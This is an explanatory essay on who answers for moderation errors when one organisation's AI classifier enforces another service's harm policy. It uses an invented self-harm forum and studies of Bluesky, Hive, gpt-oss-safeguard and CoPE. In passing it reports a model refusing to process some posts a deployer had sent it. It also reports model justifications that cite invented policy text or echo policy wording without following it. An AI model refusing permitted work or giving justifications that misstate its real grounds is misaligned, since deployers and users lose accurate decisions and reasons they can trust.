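# Accountability between classifier providers and deployers for definitions of harm

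## How a provider's classifier comes to enforce a deployer's rules

Content moderation means finding posts that break an online service's rules and acting on them, for instance by removing the post, hiding it behind a warning or suspending the account. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the rules of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's. Human moderators cannot apply rules that long to every post on a busy service, so platforms increasingly rely on classifiers, which are AI models that take in a piece of content and return a verdict or a score. Often another organisation built the classifier that a service uses.

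That organisation is the provider. The service that runs the classifier on its own traffic and acts on the results is the deployer, and the deployer's written rules on what counts as harmful are its policy. (In the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), confusingly, "provider" means the online service itself. "Platform" is the clearer word for a deployer that hosts or transmits users' content.)

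The system can make two kinds of error. Wrongful blocking is action against content that the policy, properly read, allows, or that no defensible policy would forbid. Missed harm is content that the system lets through although the policy forbids it or plainly should. Either error may come from a badly written rule, a misreading of a good rule, a change to the classifier since it was last checked, or several of these at once. Who should answer for the error depends on its cause, which the person whose post was removed is badly placed to find out.

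### An invented forum

A small, hypothetical forum supports people who self-harm or used to. Its volunteers have written a 500-word policy that lets members talk about urges, relapses and recovery but forbids them to encourage self-harm or share methods. The forum sends each new post to a classifier hosted on the provider's machines and blocks any post the classifier labels as violating.

Members write 10,000 posts a day, and 100 of these break the policy. The classifier catches 90% of the violating posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Each day, 10 harmful posts still get through, including one that encourages another member to hurt himself, and the forum blocks 99 harmless posts, including a member's account of how she recovered.

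The forum blocks 189 posts a day, and more than half of them are harmless because so few of all posts are violations. Precision, the share of flagged posts that violate, equals pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of all posts that violate, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. With p at 1%, the forum's precision is about 48%. If the volunteers had tested the same classifier on an even mix of harmful and harmless posts, they would have measured a precision of 99% and probably been satisfied.

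Real systems show the same drop. Majumdar and colleagues gave four general-purpose models Bluesky's full policy and had people label the same posts by hand. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, the models' precision was 0.87 or 0.88. On randomly chosen posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules, it fell to between 0.31 and 0.55. These lower values are rough because the random sample held only 27 violating posts, but precision fell as the arithmetic predicts.

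### From the rule to the appeal

What happens to the recovery story depends first on the policy, which the deployer controls and which is in place before the story is written. Vys' *Part 1*, an account by the child-safety group Vys of how it wrote a teen self-harm policy for a classifier, shows how much the policy's text matters. Vys set four possible outcomes, from immediate removal to ordinary display. Under its policy for ages 13 to 15, posts that express active suicidal thoughts are removed. Under its policy for ages 13 to 17, the same posts stay up behind a warning and are kept out of recommendations. Vys added the intermediate outcomes because it expected blunt removal to deter teenagers from seeking help and to cut them off from stories of recovery. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier of that name, similarly says that whether first-person accounts of past self-harm count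 as unsafe is a policy judgment on which there is no clear consensus. For many posts, then, the correct verdict depends on which policy has been chosen.

A deployer need not write all of its rules itself. OpenAI released ready-made teen-safety policies for developers to paste in (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). The deployer still chooses whether to adopt one, but if it does, the provider has shaped both the rule and the model.

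Next, the deployer sends the post to the classifier. The deployer chooses what to send, such as the post alone or the thread around it, and the provider sets limits on what the model can take. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE* documents one working version of this step. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) makes open-source moderation software, and its tool Coop can pass posts to CoPE, a classifier from the company Zentropi. Coop sends only text, so the classifier never receives harmful content in an attached picture, and any text beyond 8,000 tokens (word fragments) is cut off.

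CoPE returns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the model is confident of a violation. The provider's model produces this score, and the deployer has no direct control over it. Another model can apply the same policy differently. The deployer then sets the threshold above which it treats a post as violating; ROOST gives "score > 0.8" as an example. Raising the threshold misses more harm but wrongly blocks fewer posts, so the forum's 90% and 1% figures apply only to one particular threshold, and its volunteers could reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other without asking anyone.

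The deployer also decides what action to take, and providers insist on this. In the guide to its hosted moderation service, OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". According to Majumdar and colleagues, six of Bluesky's nine main labels come automatically through Hive, an outside supplier of classifiers, and human moderators assign the other three. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, report that each label carries a default action (hide, warn or ignore), that users can change most of these settings, and that the app then applies the result. The "porn" label arrives a median of 7.1 seconds after the post, the "rude" label after 8.4 days. Singh and colleagues agreed with 83.7% of the labels they checked, but in a random sample Bluesky had labelled only 22% of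 the posts they judged harmful. Bluesky's errors are therefore mostly missed harm, while the forum's tend to be wrongful blocking. Part of that difference comes from which mistakes each deployer chooses to tolerate.

If a person spent two minutes reviewing each of the 189 posts the classifier flags each day, the work would take more than six hours. A volunteer forum may well decide that it doesn't have the time and let the score block posts automatically, regardless of the advice in the provider's guide.

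The forum then tells the author that it has blocked her post and why. She can appeal, and somebody at the forum compares the post with the policy again. The deployer controls both steps, and the provider normally has no contact with the author. The law partly governs these steps for platforms in the European Union. *All DSA Articles*, an unofficial guide to the Digital Services Act, lists a duty to explain moderation decisions to the users they affect (Article 17) and a duty to run an internal complaints system (Article 20). It also lists an exemption for micro and small platforms from most of the platform-specific duties. When the system misses harm and lets the encouraging post through, no notice or appeal follows automatically, and the forum learns of the post only if a member reports it.

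### Two kinds of classifier

How much the deployer's policy affects the score depends on the kind of classifier. The provider of a fixed-taxonomy classifier sets the categories of harm in training. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, has 13 categories. Its "self-harm" category covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, and a separate category covers speakers who say that they are harming themselves or intend to. Much of what the forum's members come to talk about fits that description. The volunteers can ignore a category or change its threshold, but they can't tell the model to flag encouragement of self-harm and allow depictions of it.

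Deployers might instead rely on the narrower category for self-harm instructions, but the model performs worse on it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives scores from the model's 2024 release on a measure that summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.841 for self-harm in general, 0.826 for stated intent and 0.673 for instructions.

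These classifiers are rigid because of how providers build them. People label thousands of examples as harmful or harmless under a policy, and the model learns to distinguish the two from the labels, without access to the policy. To change the rule, the provider has to gather new labels and retrain the model.

A policy-following classifier takes both the policy and the post as input, so the forum can rewrite a sentence of its policy in the afternoon and get different verdicts that evening. Pasting a policy into a fixed-taxonomy model does not achieve this. Majumdar and colleagues tried it with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. On random Bluesky posts, it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general-purpose model Meta built it from, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap. *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card for Zentropi's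 newer classifier, reports that, across seven kinds of content, two fixed-taxonomy models averaged 0.52 and 0.58, while a policy-following model from OpenAI averaged 0.75 and Zentropi's own averaged 0.81. Zentropi tested its own product on policies its own team wrote, so these scores are poor evidence of which model is best, but they agree with the independent result on the gap between the two kinds of model.

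### gpt-oss-safeguard

The OpenAI model in that comparison is the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 alongside a 120-billion-parameter version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning and returns a conclusion, and developers decide "how, if at all" to use that conclusion.

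ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* sets out how to write the policy prompt. It has four parts:

- **Instruction**: what the model must do and in what form it must answer.
- **Definitions**: short explanations of the key terms.
- **Criteria**: what separates violating from permitted content.
- **Examples**: short cases near the boundary, on both sides of it.

ROOST and OpenAI warn against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommend having a way to send ambiguous cases to human review. In their early tests, the best length was 400 to 600 tokens. The forum's 500 words would be perhaps 650 tokens, slightly above that range.

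The deployer also chooses whether the classifier answers with a 0 or 1, a category, or a category with rule numbers and a brief rationale. This choice limits what the forum can later put in its notice. If the volunteers asked for a single digit because it was faster, they have no recorded reason to give the author of the recovery story. Not all policy-following models provide written reasoning. CoPE returns only a label and a confidence value, while *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with a quick mode for front-line filtering and a slower mode that writes out how the custom policy applies before giving a verdict.

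OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and 43.6% for the smaller. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label for every policy matched the reference. A single wrong label made the whole answer incorrect, so these figures don't mean that the models get more than half of their individual decisions wrong.

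If each input came with five policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten policies, it would correspond to about 93%. These figures are only illustrations, because OpenAI does not give the number of policies and real errors probably cluster. The score also combines wrongful blocking and missed harm, which a forum with a single policy needs to know separately. It is more useful for comparing models on the same test. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%, and the general model from which OpenAI made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 32.5%.

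In more conventional tests, the larger model's F1 score was 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot. The forum could not work out its own error rates from these scores, because its mix of posts and its policy are different.

OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in a risky domain, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. If a deployer copies this design, any post that the first classifiers miss is never checked against the policy, so rewriting the policy won't help catch it.

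### Where the model runs

gpt-oss-safeguard has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it. According to the model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger version fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and its Apache 2.0 licence permits modification and commercial use. After the download OpenAI has no part in the running of it. With a hosted service the deployer sends content to the provider's machines and gets a result back. Zentropi offers CoPE both ways, so the choice is separate from the kind of classifier. It does change who controls what:

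| | Provider hosts | Deployer hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text, for a policy-following model | Deployer | Deployer |
| Which model version runs | Provider, unless it offers fixed versions | Deployer |
| Retraining the model | Provider | Deployer, if it has the skill and the licence allows |
| Technical records of each run | Provider, which may share them | Deployer |
| Threshold, action, notice, appeal | Deployer | Deployer |

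A deployer that hosts the model itself can rerun a disputed post on exactly the same model months later. The invented forum may not be able to, because providers change the models they host. But the forum doesn't need a graphics processor or anyone who knows how to run one, which is probably reason enough for a group of volunteers to use a provider's hosted model.

### Explaining, correcting, compensating

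Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, correcting it or compensating for it. A party that can perform one of these duties may be unable to perform another.

The forum can tell the author of the recovery story which rule it applied, but it may not know why the model classified her post as a violation. A model that writes out its reasoning helps, though OpenAI cautions that the raw reasoning is meant for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. It also warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model received. A volunteer who pastes it into a notice might cite a rule the forum never wrote. The forum's members are in much the same position as citizens dealing with a government that uses AI. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that if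 the public can demand an answer from the administrator but not from the developer of the software, answerability exists "only formally, but not substantially".

Correcting a single post is easier, because the forum can restore the recovery story within minutes without anyone's permission. Preventing similar errors is harder. If the policy is unclear, the forum can rewrite it. If the policy is clear and the model misapplies it, the forum can add an example or raise the threshold, but only the provider can retrain a hosted model.

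Compensation means making good a loss, usually with money. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) distinguishes liable parties, who step forward to compensate victims, from accountable parties, who are blameworthy and step forward to answer for the harm. These may be different parties, and under strict liability the law can require payment without proof that anyone behaved badly. In the case of the post that encouraged self-harm, the forum can delete the post and explain how it got through, but neither step undoes an injury to the member who read it.

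## How the classifier shapes the definition of harm it is given

If the deployer alone decided what counts as harmful, it would be reasonable to hold only the deployer accountable for the definition, and the provider accountable only for a model that failed to apply it. Policy-following classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard seem to support this division, because the deployer supplies the policy and can rewrite it at any time. Running different models on the same posts with the same policy would test whether the deployer alone decides. If the verdicts differ, the model has contributed something to the definition.

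There is good reason to expect that they will. Suppose a member of the invented forum writes that cutting was the only thing that ever calmed her down. The forum's policy lets members talk about urges and relapses but forbids them to encourage self-harm, and its 500 words don't settle which she has done. Two volunteers who disagreed about the post could talk it over and add a sentence to the policy. The classifier returns a score either way, and where the policy doesn't cover a case, the score depends on what the model learned in training. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with hate speech. A rule against "offensive content about protected groups" lets a model rely on broad cultural associations about what is offensive. If the rule instead defines the forbidden act and lists the groups, those associations are much less useful to the model.

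### One policy, several models

Majumdar and colleagues ran a similar test with ModerationBench, a benchmark of 4,000 Bluesky posts in four sets of 1,000. The first set is a random sample. The second contains posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels, and the third contains unlabelled posts that closely resemble those in the second. The fourth contains posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. Two of the researchers independently labelled every post using Bluesky's label definitions, and another settled the disagreements. They judged that 34.6% of the posts in the third set broke the rules and that none of the organisations' posts did.

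They then split Bluesky's policy into three parts:

| Part | Rules | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 11 | 242 | A short definition of each label |
| Rationale | 88 | 1,574 | Bluesky's principles and the kinds of expression it protects |
| Details | 78 | 1,198 | What falls under each label, and the exceptions |

Each model judged the posts under four versions of the policy: labels alone, labels with the rationale, labels with the details, and all three together.

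The policy text made a large difference. Given only the labels, the models flagged many more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Google's Gemma 4 kept the same verdict on 95% of the random posts across all four versions of the policy, but most random posts are harmless under any wording. Its verdict changed on the other 5%, or about 50 posts. That is a large number compared with the roughly 43 posts it flagged under the full policy, an estimate based on its precision and recall. A deployer that writes a more detailed policy can therefore change a large share of the verdicts on posts that aren't clearly harmless.

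Models given the same policy can still flag very different shares of posts. Given Bluesky's policy, Meta's Llama 4 flagged 6.7% of the random posts and a general-purpose model from Mistral flagged 9.7%. Shieldstral, which Mistral trained specifically to accept custom policies, flagged 34.2%. The set-up may explain part of this figure, since the researchers asked Shieldstral ten separate questions about each post, one per label, and flagged the post if any answer was yes. Still, a deployer that switched from the general-purpose Mistral model to Shieldstral with this set-up would flag about three and a half times as many posts without changing its policy.

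Models can also agree that a post breaks the rules but disagree about which rule. Of all the pairs that Majumdar and colleagues compared, Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 matched most closely. On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, their agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After each verdict on these posts, the researchers asked the model for a short justification and the exact policy passages that supported it. Neither model ever cited 40% of the policy's 177 rules.

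Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 cited the rules with similar frequency when they gave the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82), but less so when their labels differed (0.58). When Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" and Qwen3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions, which allow crude language that isn't aimed at anyone. Gemma 4 labelled an obscene post about Christ "intolerance", treating it as an attack on Christians, while Qwen3.5 labelled it "rude", pointing to the crude language.

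Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each disagreement. Where Gemma 4 had chosen "sexual" and Qwen3.5 "porn", they preferred Gemma 4's choice in 89% of cases, so most of those disagreements look like mistakes by Qwen3.5. Where the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Even people who have studied the policy closely can't settle those posts by applying it, so a deployer that picks a model also unknowingly picks how they are classified.

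The citations are weaker evidence than the verdicts. The researchers asked for them afterwards, so a model that had chosen "rude" for some other reason would probably still have quoted the definition of "rude". The citations do show that the policy contains text to support either verdict.

Providers can also override the deployer's policy more directly. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash refused to process up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, while the open-weight models refused none. Majumdar and colleagues link the refusals to the usage policies that apply to models accessed through a provider's interface.

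### Hive's classes inside Bluesky's labels

The details that improved the models' results came mostly from Hive, a classifier provider, rather than from Bluesky. Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators apply, so for the six labels that it automates through Hive, Majumdar and colleagues took the details from Hive's documentation and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet turn them into policy points. For the three labels that people assign, they borrowed phrases from Bluesky's transparency report.

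Bluesky's live system divides the work similarly. Bluesky sends each image in a post to Hive, whose classifier returns 128 scores for classes such as sexual activity, self-harm or a visible corpse. Bluesky's open-source software then uses fixed thresholds to convert the scores into labels. A self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the "self-harm" label, and a sexual-activity score of at least 0.90 triggers "porn". Bluesky decides which classes count towards a label and how high the score must be, while Hive decides what belongs in each class.

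The provider's and deployer's definitions don't always match. Bluesky describes its "self-harm" label as one for content that promotes self-harm. Hive's class is wider in one respect, since it includes, as Majumdar and colleagues summarise it, any picture of self-inflicted cuts or burn scars. Someone who posts a photograph of old scars to mark a year of recovery might therefore be wrongly labelled as promoting self-harm, although Bluesky's guidelines welcome stories of recovery if they carry an appropriate label. Hive's class is also narrower in another respect. Bluesky means the label to cover "triggering stories", but an image classifier can't detect a story told in text, so it can miss harm that Bluesky wants labelled.

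Most of Bluesky's labels depend on classes like these. Singh and colleagues collected 10.7 million labels that Bluesky's moderation service had applied to posts in 2025. Of these, 7.3 million were "porn", 2.2 million "sexual" and 271,000 "nudity". Bluesky automates all three labels through Hive, and together they make up about 91% of the total.

Bluesky is still responsible for choosing Hive, setting the thresholds and deciding whether to send doubtful images to its moderators. But if a single class covers two things that Bluesky would like to treat differently, Bluesky receives one score for both, and only Hive can change the class.

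### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or closeness. Whether it does harm depends on who is speaking and to whom, and the text often leaves this out. Reclaimed slurs are therefore a hard test of whether a written definition can control a classifier.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 English-language posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Chance and Chang compared these judgments with the output of four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation service, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and a model they call WildChat), and Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier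 that is being retired.

No system agreed well with the annotators. Overall Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and nearly every value for the n-word was negative. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have given about 59% accuracy. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only after Chance and Chang had supplied definitions. WildGuard, built to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

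A provider's model can depart even from the provider's own written definition of harm, as in the case of LlamaGuard 3. Its hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics. Chance and Chang argue that a group's own use of reclaimed slurs does neither, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and the n-word at high rates.

They then gave explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems that could accept them. With the same definitions, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat.

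When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The statement worked much like a higher threshold, though a deployer would probably conclude from the improvement that the model was applying the new rule. The average probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13.

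The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. Words from the supplied text, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became prominent in the justifications. "Reclamatory", which appeared in the new prompt and had not been prominent before, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it.

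That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Word frequencies and F1 scores have no common scale, and a rise of 0.27 in F1 is a substantial change in decisions. The second prompt also included an instruction, given to the annotators but missing from the first prompt, to assume that the author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement may come from that instruction rather than from the definitions. The results for OpenAI's moderation service need particular care because Chance and Chang say it returns scores but analyse written justifications from it.

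A justification in the deployer's vocabulary is poor evidence that the model applied the deployer's definition. If the forum's volunteers read a fluent explanation that repeats their policy, they may credit the verdict to their rule even if the model would have reached the same verdict without it.

Chance and Chang also found that neither general-purpose systems nor those built for moderation were consistently better. The individual system mattered more than its type, so whether a member's reclaimed slur stays up may depend mainly on which provider the platform uses.

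### Equally accurate models, opposite verdicts

Choosing only among models that score equally well would not be enough to reduce this dependence, because models with the same average accuracy can classify the same post differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

If two classifiers each get a share *e* of posts wrong, with *e* no more than one half, their verdicts can differ on any share of posts from zero to 2*e*, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The invented forum's classifier makes 109 mistakes a day, 10 missed harms and 99 wrongful blocks. A second classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate could make its 109 mistakes on entirely different posts. The two would then disagree about 218 posts a day but score the same on the forum's usual measures of accuracy. The second classifier would have let the member publish the recovery story that the first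 one blocked.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how far this happens in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, numbers that fix the chance element in training and are unrelated to any policy. For about 30% of the posts, the verdict could change with the seed. Human annotators had agreed unanimously on some of these posts, so ambiguity in the post does not explain every case. Verdicts were also more arbitrary for text that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for text tagged as misogynistic or misandrist.

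The 30% figure comes from older classifiers, which learned fixed categories from labelled examples, and it may not hold for current policy-following models. It also includes every post on which at least two of the retrained models could disagree, so any given pair would disagree on at most 30% of posts, and probably fewer. The underlying problem is more general, because any provider that trains a model makes choices that the deployer's policy does not determine.

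It is unclear how much of the disagreement in ModerationBench comes from this source. Majumdar and colleagues say the disagreement mostly reflects different interpretations of the policy, not random variation. But they removed the randomness from each model's answers and didn't retrain any of the models, so their experiment could not show whether training with a different seed would have changed the answers.

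Gomez and colleagues point out that when a decision to remove a post depends on choices made during training, nobody can identify it or appeal against it by probing the finished model. The forum could explain its policy perfectly and still have no reason to give the person whose post it removed. Only the provider could retrain the model several times and find the posts on which the versions give conflicting results.

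### Training a model to depend on the policy

Providers can reduce their influence on the definition through training. Chakrabarti and colleagues, two of whom work at Zentropi, developed a method called contradictory example training for the company's CoPE classifier. Training presents the model with the same post many times, each time with a different policy and the label that policy requires. For example, a narrow hate-speech policy might allow a post that a broader one forbids. A model that had only learned to recognise hateful-looking posts would mislabel that post under one of the two policies, so the model has to use the policy text to do well.

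This only works if each policy leads to a clear answer. To make each policy clear, the team wrote a draft and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a labelling tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both wordings. The team reviewed the posts whose two labels differed, since these tended to expose ambiguous phrases, and revised the policy. They repeated this until the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

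They made four more versions of each finished policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some subject areas they also made small changes to each version, such as taking one group off the list of protected groups. This could turn one original policy into 15 to 25 variants.

The team tested CoPE on posts and policy variants kept out of training. It reached an F1 score of 91% on hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o, and both models scored 88% on self-harm. On harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%. These are good results for a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

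They are less conclusive about whether CoPE follows any policy it is given. The team wrote most of the test policies by the same process as the training policies. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset from other researchers, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%. LlamaGuard 3 scored 83% and ShieldGemma 82%, though Chakrabarti and colleagues class both as models with fixed taxonomies. Because those two did almost as well, the Ethos results provide little evidence about the ability to follow unfamiliar rules.

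The method could also let another provider influence CoPE. The team set aside every post that SafetyKit labeled the same way under both wordings. If GPT-4 misapplied a policy in the same way both times, the error could enter CoPE's training data unnoticed.

The method's limits matter most for the cases that cause the most trouble. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained and tested CoPE only on English text and yes-or-no questions. They left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on facts outside the post, and they accept that highly subjective categories may never be clear enough. The reclaimed slurs are such a case, because the verdict often depends on who is speaking. The forum could probably get more consistent verdicts by rewriting "encourage self-harm" as a list of forbidden statements, but it would lose some of the judgment that its volunteers use when they know the member.

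Even so, contradictory training weakens any claim by a provider that the classifier's influence on the definition of harm is beyond its control. If a provider can train a model to depend more on the deployer's text, the influence that remains is partly the provider's choice. The deployer can write a clearer policy, but it can't train a hosted model this way.

### Policies that the provider drafts

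A provider can also shape the definition openly, by writing it, as OpenAI does with its ready-made teen-safety policies. A developer that pastes in such a template keeps more control over it than Bluesky has over a Hive class, because the developer can delete or rewrite any line. The provider can test the wording on its own model before release, with more labelled posts than a group of volunteers is likely to have. A small service may therefore get fewer misreadings from a template than from a policy it wrote itself.

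The services with most to gain from a template are often the least able to judge it. The forum's volunteers have no child-safety specialist and no labelled posts to test a template on. Vys' two self-harm policies for teenagers, for instance, treat the same post about suicidal thoughts differently, and a volunteer who pasted in either one might not realise they were choosing how such posts would be treated.

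Templates may also make services more alike. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that steerable models will let small communities enforce their own standards, though they say this depends on patterns of adoption they can't predict. If hundreds of small services paste in the same template, they will share one set of standards, and they will all miss the same harms if the template omits something.

Providers' advice on how to write policies also shapes definitions of harm, though more mildly. OpenAI and ROOST found that short policies worked best with gpt-oss-safeguard, whereas the general-purpose models in ModerationBench did better when given more of Bluesky's much longer policy. The best length may differ between models, but a deployer that shortens its policy to suit one model has to leave something out, and more cases will then depend on the model's training.

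The forum can fairly answer for adopting a template and for any changes it makes. But if a member asks why the rule covers what it does, the volunteers may have no reasons of their own, because the provider's staff chose the wording.

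## Telling a badly written policy from a misreading classifier

When the forum wrongly blocks a member's recovery story, the volunteers can restore it without knowing what went wrong, but they need to know the cause to prevent similar errors. A better policy won't help if the model misapplies it, and a better model will only apply a bad rule more faithfully. The mistake is a policy error if it follows from what the policy contains or leaves out, and an interpretation error if the classifier misreads a policy that is clear to human readers.

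In practice there are five places where an error can enter:

| Where the error enters | Example from the forum | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | The policy forbids naming any implement, so it forbids a post about throwing away razor blades | Forum |
| Translation into a prompt | The volunteers agreed on an exception for recovery stories, but nobody copied it into the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt |
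| Unclear wording | "Encourage" may or may not cover a member who says that cutting calmed her down | Forum |
| Misreading of clear wording | The policy plainly allows accounts of relapse, and the classifier labels one as violating | Provider, though the forum can sometimes work around it |
| Threshold or action | The classifier gives a post a middling score, and the forum blocks it when a warning would have done | Forum |

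The second and fifth are the easiest to check. Somebody compares the prompt with the policy, or the recorded score with the threshold. Separating unclear wording from a misreading is much harder, because both look the same from outside: a post that the forum should have allowed has disappeared. (An update to the model can also introduce misreadings under an unchanged policy.)

### From policy to prompt

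A policy-following classifier often receives a shortened or rearranged version of the policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older classifiers, which learned the policy from thousands of human labels, so one annotator's odd reading had little effect. A prompt goes directly to the model, so its wording has to convey everything the policy's writers meant.

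Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested this on user requests for playlists, drawn from a set of 2,115 that moderators at a music platform had labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several styles. The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the verbose version was the least. A version with altered punctuation scored 78.90% and a more concise version scored 78.97%, but they gave different answers on some requests. Some of those differences may be chance, since a model can answer an identical prompt differently twice. Still, a service that compared only the two accuracy figures would miss that the choice between these versions could affect some users.

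*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as content moderators, reports larger swings in error rates. On one set of test cases, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items under the original prompt and 49% after a rewording. On another, Gemma-2-9B missed 6% of the harmful items at first and 46% after the researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". The swap did not change the definition of harm, so responsibility for this kind of error lies with whoever designed the answer format. That could be the forum, or the provider if the format came from its template. Both models are small and fairly old, so current ones may be steadier.

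Palla and colleagues argue that accountability is hard to assign after a bad outcome. It is difficult to tell whether the policy language, the model's interpretation of it or the interaction of the two caused the outcome, and policy writers, prompt engineers and the model's provider have all contributed.

### Does the text settle the case?

Blaming a classifier for misreading a policy assumes that the policy has a correct reading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows an approach from law that treats a rule as ambiguous in a given situation to the extent that reasonable interpreters disagree about it. An interpreter counts as reasonable if their reading relies on the text, has some legal or practical support, and doesn't contradict itself.

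Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a score in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. Each reader answers whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. "Yes" then "no" counts as 1, "no" then "yes" as 0, and two identical answers as 0.5. If *x* is the average across readers, disagreement on the case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everybody confidently agrees and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. The policy's score is the average disagreement across all the cases tried.

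Suppose ten people read the post by the member who said that cutting calmed her down. Seven think the policy permits it and three think the policy prohibits it, so the disagreement score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.84. If all ten had answered that the policy neither permits nor prohibits the post, the score would be 1, even though they agree with each other. The formula can be split to separate readers' indecision from disagreement between them, which helps the policy's writer see what to fix. Readers who can't decide have probably found a gap in the policy, while confident readers who disagree have probably found a word that people understand differently.

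It would be much cheaper to ask a language model how ambiguous the policy is. Dong and colleagues tried this on policies written to mislead, such as ones that sound decisive but divide their readers, and the direct ratings failed. A panel of simulated readers, each judging concrete cases, did separate the policies that divide readers from those that don't. Its scores also correlated with human readers' scores, but only in one domain, university rules on speech. A small service could use such a panel to find weak passages, but the results would be a poor basis for assigning blame.

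In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, Reddit researchers O'Herlihy and Català (2026) applied a related method to real moderation decisions. They gave an auditing model the post, the community's rules and a proposed decision. The model had to cite a rule, indicate whether the rules would also support the opposite decision, and only then judge whether the proposed decision was defensible. In a sample weighted towards contested cases, Reddit's human moderators and the moderation model disagreed 6,760 times. The auditing model found no support in the rules for the moderation model's decision in 1,311 of these cases (19.4%). In the other 80.6%, either the rules supported both outcomes or the moderation model had followed the written rule while the human applied an unwritten one.

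The 19.4% may well underestimate misreadings, because "defensible" is a generous standard that includes decisions an ambiguous rule could reasonably support. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and people checked its work on only 30 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.66. It was also inconsistent. O'Herlihy and Català reran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested decisions, half of them chosen because earlier results had varied. For 44 of the 100 decisions, the verdict was "indefensible" in between 10% and 90% of the runs.

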